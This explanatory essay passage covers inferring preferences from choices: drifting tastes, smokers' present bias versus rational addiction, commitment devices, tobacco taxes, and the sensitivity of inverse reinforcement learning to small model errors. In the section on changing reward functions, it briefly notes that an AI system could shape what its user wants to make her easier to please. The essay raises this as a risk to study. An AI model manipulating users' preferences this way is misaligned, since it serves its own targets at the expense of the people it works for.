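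The same ambiguity arises when a patient observer judges an impatient person and both discount exponentially, so hyperbolic discounting is not the whole cause. If the observer judges an exponential discounter by her own discount rate, all the reward functions that fit her noisy behaviour lead to the same recommended policy in the environment where she was observed. The ambiguity arises when the observer tries to correct for her discounting, as anyone who regards it as a bias must.

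The theorem concerns behaviour in a single environment, so a new choice could distinguish between the two columns. Suppose the gym also sells a membership that obliges her to exercise and costs 0.1 less. If she wants to be fit, she expects to exercise anyway, so she takes the cheaper one. If she only likes being a member, the obligation lowers the plan's value from 1 to 0.6, so she refuses it. Background knowledge also helps, because few people get much pleasure from owning a gym membership, but the conclusion then rests on that knowledge rather than on her behaviour.

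### When tastes really change

Present bias and a change of taste can each lead a woman on a diet to plan on salad and then order a burger. Asking her to choose a meal for next month helps distinguish them. She will probably still choose salad if she ordered the burger because it was in front of her, but she will choose a burger again if she has stopped caring about the diet.

Most methods for inferring wants assume that tastes stay fixed. Suppose Clara eats meat at 90% of her meals for three years, then at 10% in the fourth. An observer who pools the four years sees meat at 70% of meals. Using the noisily rational model from the last section with a rationality coefficient of 1, he concludes that she values meat above the alternative by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The correct figure was 2.2 for the first three years and is now −2.2. The pooled estimate is wrong for both periods, and it has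 the wrong sign for her current preference.

One remedy is to give old choices less weight. *Controllable AI* (2026) cites work that bounded the losses from drifting preferences by discounting old data exponentially. Direct preference optimisation, a common way of training language models on people's comparisons, deteriorated under the same drift. Similarly, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes an algorithm that can follow a reward function as it jumps, because it updates its estimate with a fixed step size, so new observations don't count for less as data builds up.

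Even an observer who gradually forgets old choices will lag behind a change in what someone wants, though. If he halves the weight of Clara's choices each year, her weighted share of meals with meat is still 47%, so he thinks she hardly minds either way. In a simulation of a system that summarises product reviews, *PREFER* (2026) likewise found that estimates of a shopper's interests lagged behind the real ones. A version that randomly varied the evidence it showed recovered better, apparently because it was less likely to keep showing what the shopper used to care about. Faster forgetting would shorten the lag, but it would also discard good evidence about people whose tastes had not changed.

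Another approach is to look for the moments when wants change. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that letting rewards vary makes the inference even more ambiguous, because a different reward function at every moment can explain any behavior. They therefore look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, keeping one reward function for as long as it fits and then starting a new one.

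They tested it on a simulated agent that moved around a small grid for 50 steps and whose wants changed five times. Given the agent's exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. When it had to estimate the policy from recorded journeys, it needed 8 million journeys to find all five. With 1 million it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 only about one. It never found too many changes, so when data is scarce it merges periods in which the agent's wants differed. Nobody has millions of recordings of the same person's life, so an observer of real people will have to pool data from many individuals or assume much more about how tastes change.

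Wants can also alternate within hours. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, studied ten thirsty mice exploring a dark maze for seven hours. The mice could drink at only one spot, at most once every 90 seconds. The method allows several reward functions and uses a small neural network to estimate, from what a mouse has done so far, which one is guiding it. With three reward functions, it recovered patterns that match seeking water, going home and exploring. It predicted unseen behaviour better than an earlier method with a shorter memory. The researchers chose to use three reward functions, partly because adding more improved predictions little.

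The mouse's wants may not change. We could say that it always wants water when thirsty and home when not, and that only its thirst changes. Thoma's flatmate had the same choice between describing the options more fully and saying that her tastes had changed. The two descriptions may predict choices equally well. The difference matters when someone has to decide whether an earlier want still counts, because a person who isn't thirsty now still wants to have water when they get thirsty.

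A person's choices may also change because she is finding out what she has liked all along. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. If her tastes changed, the comedies she watched early on were good choices at the time, but if she was learning, they were experiments, and an observer should not count them as evidence that she ever preferred comedies to thrillers.

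Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can learn a person's best choice if her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, he can just assume that her latest choice is her favourite. But he can't count on learning her full reward function. Once she watches only thrillers, he can't tell whether she likes comedies nearly as much or hates them. He can learn more from someone who learns what she likes but still chooses noisily, because how often she picks comedies shows how much she likes them compared with thrillers.

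### Which period's wants should count?

Even an observer who knows exactly when a person's wants changed has to decide which wants to act on. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. If she is just hungry, her first instruction works as a commitment device, and there is a good case for honouring it. If she has reconsidered how she wants to live, an assistant that refused would be enforcing wishes she no longer has.

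Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every set of wants the person could come to have. They compare eight rules for such cases and find a serious flaw in each. Five of the rules directly answer the question of whose wants count.

| Wants that count | Reason for the rule | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those she had at the start | Nobody gains by changing her mind | It holds her to wants she has outgrown |
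| Those she has at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | It can favour turning her into someone easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | People's judgement tends to improve | It ignores all her earlier objections |
| One privileged set, such as her wants corrected for bias | Some wants are more reliable guides than others | Somebody has to choose the set |
| All those she could have, acting only if none of them would prefer inaction | No version of her has grounds for complaint | Often only inaction passes |

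The second problem is especially serious for systems that can influence what their users like. But the rules conflict even without manipulation. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that goes by his starting wants should push him into poetry and keep him there in misery, while one that goes by his final wants should discourage an ambition he sincerely holds today.

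The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that people should weigh the values of their past, present and future selves together. Writing for Cardiff University, he describes the present self as deciding on behalf of all of them. It may give its own values somewhat more weight, but it owes something to the selves who will live with the result, and perhaps to past selves who made sacrifices for it.

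Suppose a woman values having a child at 2 and remaining childless at 5, but would value having a child at 9 if she became a mother. If she stayed childless, her values would not change. With equal weights on her present and future selves, having a child scores 5.5 on average and remaining childless scores 5. If her present self counts double, having a child scores about 4.3 and remaining childless still scores 5. Which option scores higher therefore depends on the weights, which her behaviour doesn't reveal.

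Her behaviour also doesn't show whether her 9 as a mother is on the same scale as her 5 today. Behaviour fixes rewards only relative to the rationality coefficient, so an observer could double all the numbers for one period of her life, assume a lower coefficient and fit her choices equally well. That would change the average and might change the advice. To use Pettigrew's method, the observer must add an assumption about how strongly she wants things at different ages.

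## Does smoking show that smokers want to smoke?

A present-biased smoker can smoke every day while always preferring to quit tomorrow, so his smoking is poor evidence of what he wants. But many economists think that smokers weigh the pleasure against the harm and decide that smoking is worth it, and much of what looks like weakness of will fits this theory. We can't tell from cigarette sales alone which account is right.

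### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts look ahead and follow a consistent plan for getting the most utility over their lives. In their model, every smoker has a stock of past smoking. Each cigarette adds to the stock, and part of it fades with time. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, write a simple version of this as

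Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)(Sₜ + aₜ),

where S is the stock, a is the amount smoked in a period and d is the share of the stock that fades. If half of it fades each week, someone who takes up smoking at 100 cigarettes a week has a stock of 50 after one week, 75 after two and 87.5 after three.

A larger stock makes the smoker worse off, because his health suffers and each cigarette satisfies him less. It also makes him want the next cigarette more. A rational smoker knows both, and smokes only if the cigarette is worth its full price to him, which is what he pays in the shop plus the value of the later harm.

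The theory can explain some behaviour that seems to count against it. Heavy smokers often have to give up all at once, which looks like the tactic of someone who can't trust himself with a single cigarette. Becker and Murphy show that when an addiction is strong enough, there is a critical level of the stock. A smoker just above that level does best to go on smoking heavily, while one just below it does best to stop, because a cigarette today is worth much less to someone who will not be smoking later. A small event, such as a price rise, can therefore make a rational smoker give up overnight, accepting a large short-run loss for a larger long-run gain.

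Rational addicts don't have to be happy either. People often take up smoking or drinking after a divorce or the loss of a job, and Becker and Murphy think these people would be even unhappier without it. When a smoker says he wants to stop but can't, Becker and Murphy compare him to a single person who says she wants to marry but can't. Both mean that they will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term difficulties. On this reading, Bob is telling his doctor how hard it is to stop, which is consistent with buying cigarettes on the way home.

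### Next year's price

Economists can test the theory by checking whether people who expect cigarettes to become expensive smoke less now, as they should if smoking today makes smoking next year more enjoyable.

Suppose Dora is deciding whether to smoke this year and next. The harm from smoking this year would outweigh the pleasure by 1, but smoking would also give her a taste for cigarettes, making next year's smoking worth 2 to her instead of 0. Smoking in both years is worth −1 + 2 = 1, so she starts. If the government announces a tax that will cost her 2 next year, smoking in both years is worth −1, so she doesn't start, even though this year's price hasn't changed. Someone who never looked ahead would ignore the announcement.

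Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman tested this in 1994 with American data from 1955 to 1985, and found that cigarette sales in a state were lower when the price was going to be higher the following year. Several later studies found the same. Gruber and Köszegi doubt that these results show foresight. They traced 160 state tax increases between 1973 and 1996 and found that legislatures had passed only 8 of them a year or more in advance, so smokers would have had to guess the rest. The pattern could also arise if states raised taxes after smoking had already begun to decline. When Gruber and Köszegi repeated the analysis with taxes in place of prices and allowed each state its own trend, higher taxes next year went with more smoking this year, not less.

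Gruber and Köszegi then devised a better test, using the gap between the day a state passes a tax increase and the day it takes effect. Sales figures are unsuitable for this test because people stock up before the tax rises. In November 1988, California announced that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to about 6. Gruber and Köszegi instead used American birth certificates, which since 1989 have recorded how much the mother smokes. They found that the announcement of a 10% price rise reduced mothers' smoking by about 1.8% before the rise took effect.

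The margin of error is wide, and women who have just given birth are not typical smokers. But the estimate changed little when Gruber and Köszegi allowed for state trends, and it is hard to explain if smokers think only of the present. Some smokers may look further ahead than others. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990), Chaloupka found that younger and less educated people behaved much more short-sightedly than older and better educated ones.

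### The smoker who means to stop tomorrow

Becker and Murphy's smoker looks ahead and also sticks to his plans. Gruber and Köszegi keep the stock of past smoking but give the smoker present bias. The two kinds of smoker can look alike. Suppose that a cigarette brings a pleasure of 5 now and does harm later. One man puts the harm at 8 but gives everything after today half weight. Another puts the harm at 4 and gives the future full weight. Both men smoke, because each weighs a harm of 4 against a pleasure of 5.

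| | Present-biased smoker | Consistent smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Today's cigarette | 5 against 4: smokes | 5 against 4: smokes |
| Tomorrow's cigarette, as he sees it today | 2.5 against 4: plans not to smoke | 5 against 4: plans to smoke |
| Today's cigarette with a tax of 2 | 3 against 4: doesn't smoke | 3 against 4: doesn't smoke |
| Effect of not smoking, with the future at full weight | Gains 3 | Loses 1 |

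Both men smoke every day at the old price and stop when the tax comes in. An economist with a complete record of their purchases would have no reason to think they differed, yet the tax helps the present-biased man and hurts the consistent one. They differ in what they plan and in whether they would welcome the tax. The present-biased man would agree to be fined 2 for smoking tomorrow if he foresaw that he would otherwise smoke, but the consistent man would refuse.

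Announcing the tax in advance doesn't separate the two kinds of smoker either. In Gruber and Köszegi's model, if cigarettes are addictive enough, a present-biased smoker cuts down when he hears that the price will rise, because he expects to smoke less after the rise and cutting down now will make that easier. In principle, the two kinds should respond differently to price rises one month and two months away, but Gruber and Köszegi's estimates were too imprecise to detect a difference. Piccoli and Tiezzi point out that the standard equation for rational addiction cannot separate the discount that smokers apply in the short run from the one they apply in the long run. So evidence that smokers look ahead doesn't show that they keep to their plans.

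### What smokers expect of themselves

*Adult Smoking Cessation* found that in 2022, 67.7% of American adult smokers wanted to stop and 53.3% had tried within the past year. Only 8.8% had recently succeeded, meaning they had stopped in the past year and stayed off cigarettes for at least six months. These figures are self-reported, and nobody tested the respondents for nicotine.

The gap between 67.7% and 8.8% is what we would expect if most smokers were like the man who always means to stop tomorrow. But Becker and Murphy argue that a rational smoker who doesn't know which method will suit him may try chewing gum, then a clinic, and fail several times before something works. Only 38.3% of Americans who tried to stop used counselling or medication, so many failed attempts may have been harder than they needed to be. A smoker can also want to quit without planning to, just as someone can want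 to speak Italian for decades without intending to take a class.

Forecasts are more useful because we can check them. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of that group had stopped by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were still smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue. Gruber and Köszegi, who report these figures, take them as clear evidence that young people underestimate how likely they are to keep smoking.

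The figures show that heavy teenage smokers can barely predict whether they will stop. That is a serious problem for a theory in which people plan their addictions, but it isn't proof of present bias. A teenager without present bias would make the same mistake if he underestimated how strong the craving would become.

Older smokers have had time to learn how hard it is to stop. Gruber and Köszegi cite estimates that 38 million of the 46 million Americans who smoked in 1993 had tried to stop, that the average smoker tried about every eight and a half months, and that 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. A consistent smoker might keep trying in the hope that stopping will be easier that week. Gruber and Köszegi find it implausible that people learn so slowly, or that stopping is so much easier at some times than at others.

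### A contract to stop

Demand for commitment devices such as the gym's fine is better evidence, because consistent people have no use for them. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish these devices from quitting aids such as nicotine gum, which make going without cigarettes less unpleasant. A consistent smoker could well buy the gum, but he would not tear up a dollar bill for every cigarette he smoked above a daily limit, as people in one experiment did.

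Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers a commitment device in a randomised trial on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Staff from a local bank recruited 2,000 smokers in the street. They offered 781 of them a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. At the end, customers took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned their money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Another 603 people received cards with pictures of what smoking does to the body, and the remaining 616 were the control group.

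Eighty-three people, or 11%, signed the contract. By the end they had deposited about 550 pesos ($11) on average. That was around a fifth of a month's income and roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months.

A year after the start, the bank gave everyone it could find a urine test at short notice. No deposits were at stake by then, so nobody had a financial reason to cheat. People who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how the researchers counted those who missed the test. This was an increase of about a third. The cards made no detectable difference.

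The estimate may overstate the contract's effect. An effect of 3.4 percentage points among 781 people means that about 27 more people stopped smoking, but only 21 of those who signed passed the test after a year, and some of them would have stopped anyway. Either the offer alone encouraged some people who turned it down, as Giné and colleagues think possible, or the true effect was smaller. The estimates are barely statistically significant, so chance could easily account for the difference.

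Still, 83 people put their own money at risk, which is hard to explain if they were all consistent. Those who signed were more likely to say they avoided places that made them want to smoke, although this link was weaker once the researchers allowed for other differences between people. At least one person signed for a reason other than the penalty. He told an interviewer he had joined to save for medicine for his wife, who had cancer. The bank's weekly visits to collect deposits may also have attracted people, because 12% signed when the offer included visits and only 4% when it did not.

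The refusals are harder to interpret. About 500 of the people who refused had said that they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives. Some may have been naive and believed that they could stop without help, while others may not have trusted a bank employee who approached them in the street. Some may have been consistent smokers whose wish to stop was only a wish that stopping were easier.

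Of the 83 who signed, 54 failed the test at six months and lost their deposits. A person who perfectly foresaw his own temptation would not sign a contract he was going to break, so many must have either overestimated what a small deposit could do or taken a gamble. Giné and colleagues suggest that their results come from people who are partly aware of their problem. If so, counting signatures understates how many smokers have a problem with temptation, because it misses those who don't know they have one.

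### Happier when cigarettes cost more?

In the table above, the tax makes one man better off and the other worse off. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2002) investigates which outcome is more common, using surveys that asked people how happy they were. The surveys cover the United States from 1973 to 1998 and Canada from 1985 to 1998, when states and provinces changed their cigarette taxes at different times.

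A tax rise changes who smokes, so they couldn't just compare smokers before and after one. Instead, they used age, income, education and other facts to predict how likely each person was to smoke. They then checked whether likely smokers became happier or less happy relative to unlikely smokers in the same place. This comparison also removes the influence of anything that affects everyone in a state equally, such as a recession.

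People predicted to be smokers became less unhappy when cigarette taxes rose. In the United States, each extra cent of tax reduced the share of them who called themselves "not too happy" by 0.156 percentage points, and the equivalent figure in Canada was 0.048. Gruber and Mullainathan conclude that smokers are more like someone who is present-biased, and that a tax helps them smoke less when they can't manage it on their own.

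The American estimate is suspiciously large. It implies that a tax of 50 cents a pack would raise a likely smoker's happiness as much as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest. It also implies that cutting smoking by 60% would remove all unhappiness among smokers, though they are presumably unhappy for other reasons too. Gruber and Mullainathan admit that the effects are very large, but they found much the same result after allowing for local trends, unemployment and other taxes.

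Odermatt and Stutzer (2015) later found the opposite in *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*. They applied a similar method to 1990–2011 data from 40 European countries and regions, and found that likely smokers became less satisfied with their lives when cigarettes cost more. But smokers who wanted to stop became more satisfied when their country banned smoking in public places.

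These two European findings fit together if cravings come from cues, as Bernheim and Rangel have suggested. A smoker with a craving may pay whatever a cigarette costs, so a higher price only takes more of his money. A ban on smoking in bars helps him because he no longer sits among people who are smoking. He may want to stop as sincerely as Gruber and Köszegi's smoker does, but a tax doesn't help him do it.

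### Do smokers know the risks?

Neither column of the table covers a consistent smoker who, like Bob in the earlier example, underestimates the harm of every cigarette. He plans to keep smoking and doesn't want to be fined for it, so even his plans don't reveal the mistake.

The economist Kip Viscusi argued that smokers overestimate the risk of smoking. In a 1985 survey, Americans estimated how many of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was 43 overall and 37 among smokers. Viscusi put the true figure at between 5 and 10. If smokers overestimate the danger and smoke anyway, their choice seems to be good evidence that they value smoking.

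The psychologist Paul Slovic replied that a person can give a high number for 100 strangers without applying it to himself. A young smoker may accept that a lifetime of smoking is dangerous but think that the next cigarette won't harm him and that he will stop before the damage is done. The high school seniors' forecasts show that this mistake is common. Slovic also asked smokers whether they would start again if they could live their lives over, and more than 85% of adults said no.

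Viscusi asked about what smokers know, and Slovic asked about what they wish they had done, so both sets of answers can be right. A man can know the odds of lung cancer and still have had no idea at 16 how hard it would be to stop. Slovic's result doesn't prove that he is making a mistake now, because once he is addicted, continuing to smoke may be his best option even if starting was a mistake.

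Smokers do respond to information. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that by 1975, eleven years after the US Surgeon General first reported on the dangers, cigarette consumption per person was 34% lower because of what people had learned. They present this as evidence that smokers think about the future. It also suggests that many people who smoked before 1964 did not want what they were choosing, since they chose differently once they understood the dangers.

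### If somebody raised the stakes

The economist Bryan Caplan defends the view that smokers want to smoke. In a 2006 article on the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, he starts from economists' distinction between preferences (what a person wants) and constraints (what the person is able to do). Someone with a broken spine can't walk no matter what we offer or threaten, but an alcoholic would put down his glass if someone held a gun to his head. Caplan concludes that the alcoholic is able to stop drinking and prefers not to.

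The same test seems to apply to Bob. He doesn't smoke on aeroplanes, and he would surely quit if each cigarette cost $1,000. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, 66.5% of American adults who had ever smoked had stopped by 2021, which suggests that nicotine doesn't make stopping impossible.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander has replied to Caplan several times since 2015. His main objection is that illness often makes things harder or more unpleasant without making them impossible, so the test counts too much as preference. A woman with flu stays in bed, but she would get up if the house caught fire. By Caplan's standard, she prefers to stay in bed, and flu has changed her tastes. Even if we describe her that way, it would be a poor reason to deny her treatment. Alexander also points out that people can have urges they wish they didn't have, and that calling both the urge and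 the wish preferences doesn't tell us which one to help them satisfy.

Caplan's test refutes the idea that Bob has no control over his smoking, but it can't establish much more. The two men in the table both stop when the tax makes a cigarette cost 2 more, so both pass the test, but only one of them is better off smoking. An unwilling addict, who hates his own craving, may also stop when threatened with a gun, so responding to incentives doesn't show that someone is acting on his own considered plan.

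Incentives have become a treatment called contingency management, in which patients receive vouchers or small prizes each time a test shows that they have not taken the drug. Giné and colleagues describe two American trials with smokers. In the first, modest payments at a veterans' hospital initially led more people to quit, but the effect didn't last. In the second, employees earned $250 for passing a test at six months and $400 at twelve, and the payments raised the long-term quit rate by 5.8 percentage points.

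Both sides can cite this result. It confirms Caplan's view that at least some smokers can stop when they have reason to. But Gruber and Köszegi estimate that a pack of cigarettes does its smoker about $30 of harm, mostly by shortening his life, or about $11,000 a year for someone who smokes a pack a day. If he ignores that harm but stops for $650, he is evidently giving much more weight to the payment than to his health. He may not believe in the harm, or he may value smoking at about $11,000 a year, in which case a small payment could be enough to make him stop. But the more smokers stop for small, prompt rewards, the less likely it is that they were all nearly indifferent between smoking and stopping.

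The philosopher Hanna Pickard accepts that addicts have more control than the word "compulsion" implies, and asks why they take drugs. In her account, many people do so for a purpose, such as relieving distress or getting through a life that offers them little else. Their choices then make sense even if they don't want the drug for its own sake. If Bob smokes because it is the only thing that calms him, his purchases show that he wants to be calm and hasn't found a better way. An observer who recorded only "prefers cigarettes" would miss this, and would not think to offer him another way to calm down.

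### The price of lost pleasure

Governments have to decide what smokers want before they can judge a tobacco policy. Under the older view, a tax should cover only the costs that smokers impose on other people. Economists estimated these costs to be small, so this view supports only a low tax. An article from the Cato Institute describes any further tax as "at best, paternalistic".

Gruber and Köszegi reach a very different answer because they count the harm that present-biased smokers do to themselves, which is about 100 times larger than the harm they do to others. Even with modest present bias, they find the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher than under rational addiction. They judge a smoker's welfare by his long-run preferences, which include ordinary discounting but no present bias, because he would use these preferences himself if he voted today on a tax that started tomorrow.

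This is a choice between the smoker who plans and the smoker who lights up, and his behaviour doesn't require it. But Gruber and Köszegi prove that a small tax would benefit both. Each day's smoker loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less than he would have chosen, and he gains because he will smoke slightly less on all later days. The proof assumes that he is sophisticated and that the government returns the revenue to smokers. Gruber and Köszegi think a much higher tax may be justified for naive smokers, although these smokers would feel worse off because they don't believe they need the help.

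The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, has reduced its estimates of the benefits of quitting to allow for the pleasure that smokers would lose. When it assessed its plan for graphic warnings on cigarette packets in 2011, it halved the estimated value of the extra years that people would live if they stopped smoking. When it proposed to regulate e-cigarettes and cigars in 2014, it took off about 70%.

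The reasoning is sound for a consistent, well-informed smoker. If he avoids harm worth 4 by giving up a pleasure worth 5, counting only the 4 makes the rule look good even though it has made him worse off. The present-biased man in the table also gives up a pleasure worth 5, but he avoids harm worth 8, so the right deduction for him would be 5/8, or 62.5%. So present bias alone doesn't show that the FDA's deductions were too large.

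A group of economists including Frank Chaloupka, Jonathan Gruber and Thomas Schelling objected that much of the pleasure was not real. Most smokers start before they are adults, become addicted and later regret it, so what they will pay for a cigarette is a bad measure of what they gain from it. Part of the pleasure is relief from withdrawal, which someone who stops will eventually no longer need. If relief accounts for 3 of the present-biased man's 5, he loses only 2 in the long run by stopping, and the deduction falls to 25%. The calculation should also include the withdrawal he has to get through, but that is temporary, unlike the gain in health.

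The right deduction for lost pleasure therefore depends on how much of a cigarette's appeal is enjoyment rather than relief, which purchase records can't show. The deduction also differs between people. Someone who smokes one cigar a month with friends probably loses about as much pleasure as he appears to, while someone who wakes at night to smoke probably loses much less.

E-cigarettes make the calculation harder, because they may be a bad habit for a teenager but a good substitute for a smoker. Suppose an e-cigarette would give the present-biased man a pleasure of 4 and do him a later harm of 2. He gives the harm half weight, so he values the e-cigarette at 3, compared with 1 for a cigarette, and he switches. When the harm is counted in full, he gains 2 instead of losing 3. A tax of 2.5 on e-cigarettes would lower the value he puts on them to 0.5, and he would go back to cigarettes.

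In 2022, Hunt Allcott and Charlie Rafkin tried to estimate the best tax on e-cigarettes, counting the harm that users do to themselves. They found that people bought noticeably fewer e-cigarettes when the price went up, but found little evidence that they bought more cigarettes instead. The public health experts they surveyed also thought vaping was more harmful than earlier assessments had suggested. In their simulations, the best tax was on average higher than the usual e-cigarette tax at the time. But if vaping replaces more smoking than their data indicated, and is safer than the experts believed, the best policy could be to subsidise it.

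## How far a slightly wrong model of the person misleads

Neither Becker and Murphy's planner nor Gruber and Köszegi's procrastinator describes any real smoker exactly. Every behavioural model is wrong somewhere, so an observer who infers wants from choices always faces some misspecification, a mismatch between the model she assumes and how the person really chooses. Better psychology will steadily improve her inference if a small mismatch leads only to a small mistake about what the person wants. But if a tiny mismatch can reverse the answer, she can't rely on a model just because it is nearly right.

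### Measuring the mistake

We first need a way to measure how far apart two reward functions are, and comparing the numbers directly doesn't work. Suppose Bob's rewards are +3 for a cigarette and −1 for a morning of coughing. An observer who infers +6 and −2 gets both numbers wrong by a factor of two, but she ranks every course of action as Bob does. If she infers −0.01 for something he values at +0.01, she is off by only 0.02 but has his preference backwards.

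*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* measures the distance between two reward functions based on how they rank policies. It removes the differences that can't affect the ranking, scales both functions to the same size, and takes half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Nearly all pairs, including unrelated functions, are about 0.5 apart. The loss from following the wrong function, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a fixed multiple of the distance.

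A behavioural model is robust to a particular mismatch if an observer who uses it, with unlimited data, always ends up close to the truth. If f is the model she assumes, g is how the person really behaves, and ε is the largest error we will accept, then

f(R_inferred) = g(R_true) must imply d(R_inferred, R_true) ≤ ε

for every reward function the person might have. A single exception is enough to make the model fail.

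### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches between the model and the person leave the ranking of policies exactly right. If the model assumes people always choose perfectly, any mismatch can make the ranking wrong. The noisily rational model still gives the right ranking however wrong its rationality coefficient β is. As we saw with Bob, a wrong β changes how much he seems to like smoking, but not whether he seems to prefer it.

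That guarantee assumes unlimited data, and a wrong β can still mislead an observer who has only a short record. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives an upper limit on how far a person with a different β can fall short of what the observer's model counts as best. The limit rises with the square of the relative error, so it is a hundredth as large for a 10% error as for a 100% error.

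An observer who only needs to know the person's best policy, not how all the others rank, can use the noisily rational model even when it is much less accurate. Skalse and Abate prove that it finds the best policy whenever the person takes each action at least some of the time but takes the best one most often. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern.

### A discount rate of 0.91 instead of 0.90

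None of the standard models can guarantee the right ranking if the observer is wrong about how the person discounts the future. A small example shows why even a nearly correct discount rate may not give a nearly correct reward function, although Skalse and Abate supposed it would.

Frank passes a swimming pool on his way home. He can go straight home, which is worth 0 to him, or stop at the pool first, which is worth 1, all of which he gets when he arrives there. He is noisily rational with a β of 1, so he stops 73% of the time. He gives each step 0.90 of the weight of the step before. An observer who assumes 0.91 instead can work out from the 73% that stopping is worth 1, but not how much of that comes from arriving at the pool and how much from leaving it.

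| | He likes the pool | He hates arriving and loves leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the pool | +1 | −181 |
| Going home from the pool | 0 | +200 |
| Value of stopping if the next step counts for 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of stopping if the next step counts for 0.90 | 1 | −1 |

Both columns fit everything the observer has seen. If he settles on the second and a colleague then plans Frank's evenings with the correct rate of 0.90, she will steer Frank away from a pool he likes.

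The change from the first column to the second is called potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount rate. Here Φ is −200 at the pool and 0 everywhere else, so the reward for arriving changes by 0.91 × −200 = −182 and the reward for leaving changes by +200. The two changes cancel when future rewards are discounted at 0.91. At any other rate they don't cancel, and if Φ is large enough, the difference can outweigh everything Frank cares about.

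*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that any error in the discount rate, however small, can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, which is as far as an unrelated function would be. This can happen in every environment where actions make a difference. The result covers models of perfectly rational and noisily rational people, and almost any other model with exponential discounting.

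As with the woman at the gym, the ambiguity does no harm if the observer keeps using his own rate of 0.91 to plan the same walk home, because stopping then comes out ahead in both columns. It causes trouble when someone combines the inferred rewards with a different rate or applies them to a different place.

### Slippery ground and faint preferences

Errors about how the world works have the same effect. In another example from the same paper, a man walks on a slippery grid. When he tries to step right, he is equally likely to go straight right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Suppose he dislikes going straight right (−1), enjoys sliding diagonally to the right (+2), and feels the opposite about the corresponding moves to the left. Trying to go right is then worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, so he usually tries to go right. An observer who thinks the ground is firm concludes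 that he likes moving right, even though he would want to go left on firm ground.

Even a tiny error in the observer's model of behaviour can reverse the answer. Someone who values tea above coffee by 0.001 chooses tea 50.025% of the time when β is 1, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.975% of the time. They behave almost identically, but the distance between their preferences is a full 1. That distance makes the error sound worse than it is, because it ignores how little either of them would mind getting the wrong drink. Ruling out faint preferences still doesn't restore the guarantee, because a reward function can contain large numbers that almost cancel, like Frank's −181 and +200.

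Those numbers are also the best reason to doubt that such failures are common, because the rewards needed to cause one grow as the error shrinks. If the observer assumed 0.901, he would have to believe that Frank gets −1,801 from arriving and +2,000 from leaving. If the man slipped only once in a hundred steps, sliding would have to be worth 199 to him. An observer who ruled out rewards above 10 could misjudge the value of Frank's stop by at most 0.1 when using 0.91, and would still send him to the pool. Limiting the rewards in this way can prevent these failures, but only if the person's real wants fall within the limits.

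### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found another worst case, for actions that vary continuously, such as how hard a driver presses the accelerator. For any record of such actions, they can describe a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts, but whose rewards the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. This imaginary person departs from the model only at the precise actions in the record. For example, they might press the pedal with a force of exactly 4.713 but hardly ever with 4.712. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to occur in practice, and they are probably right.

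They also prove a more hopeful result. Under two conditions, the expected squared error in the inferred rewards is at most

(2/c) × the average gap between real and predicted behaviour.

The gap between the model and the person is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. It is averaged over only the situations the person gets into, weighted by how often they arise. The quantity c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the observer moves away from her best estimate. Halving the gap halves the limit on the error.

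One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best, which excludes Frank's table. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* objects that most real problems don't meet it. The other condition is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition.

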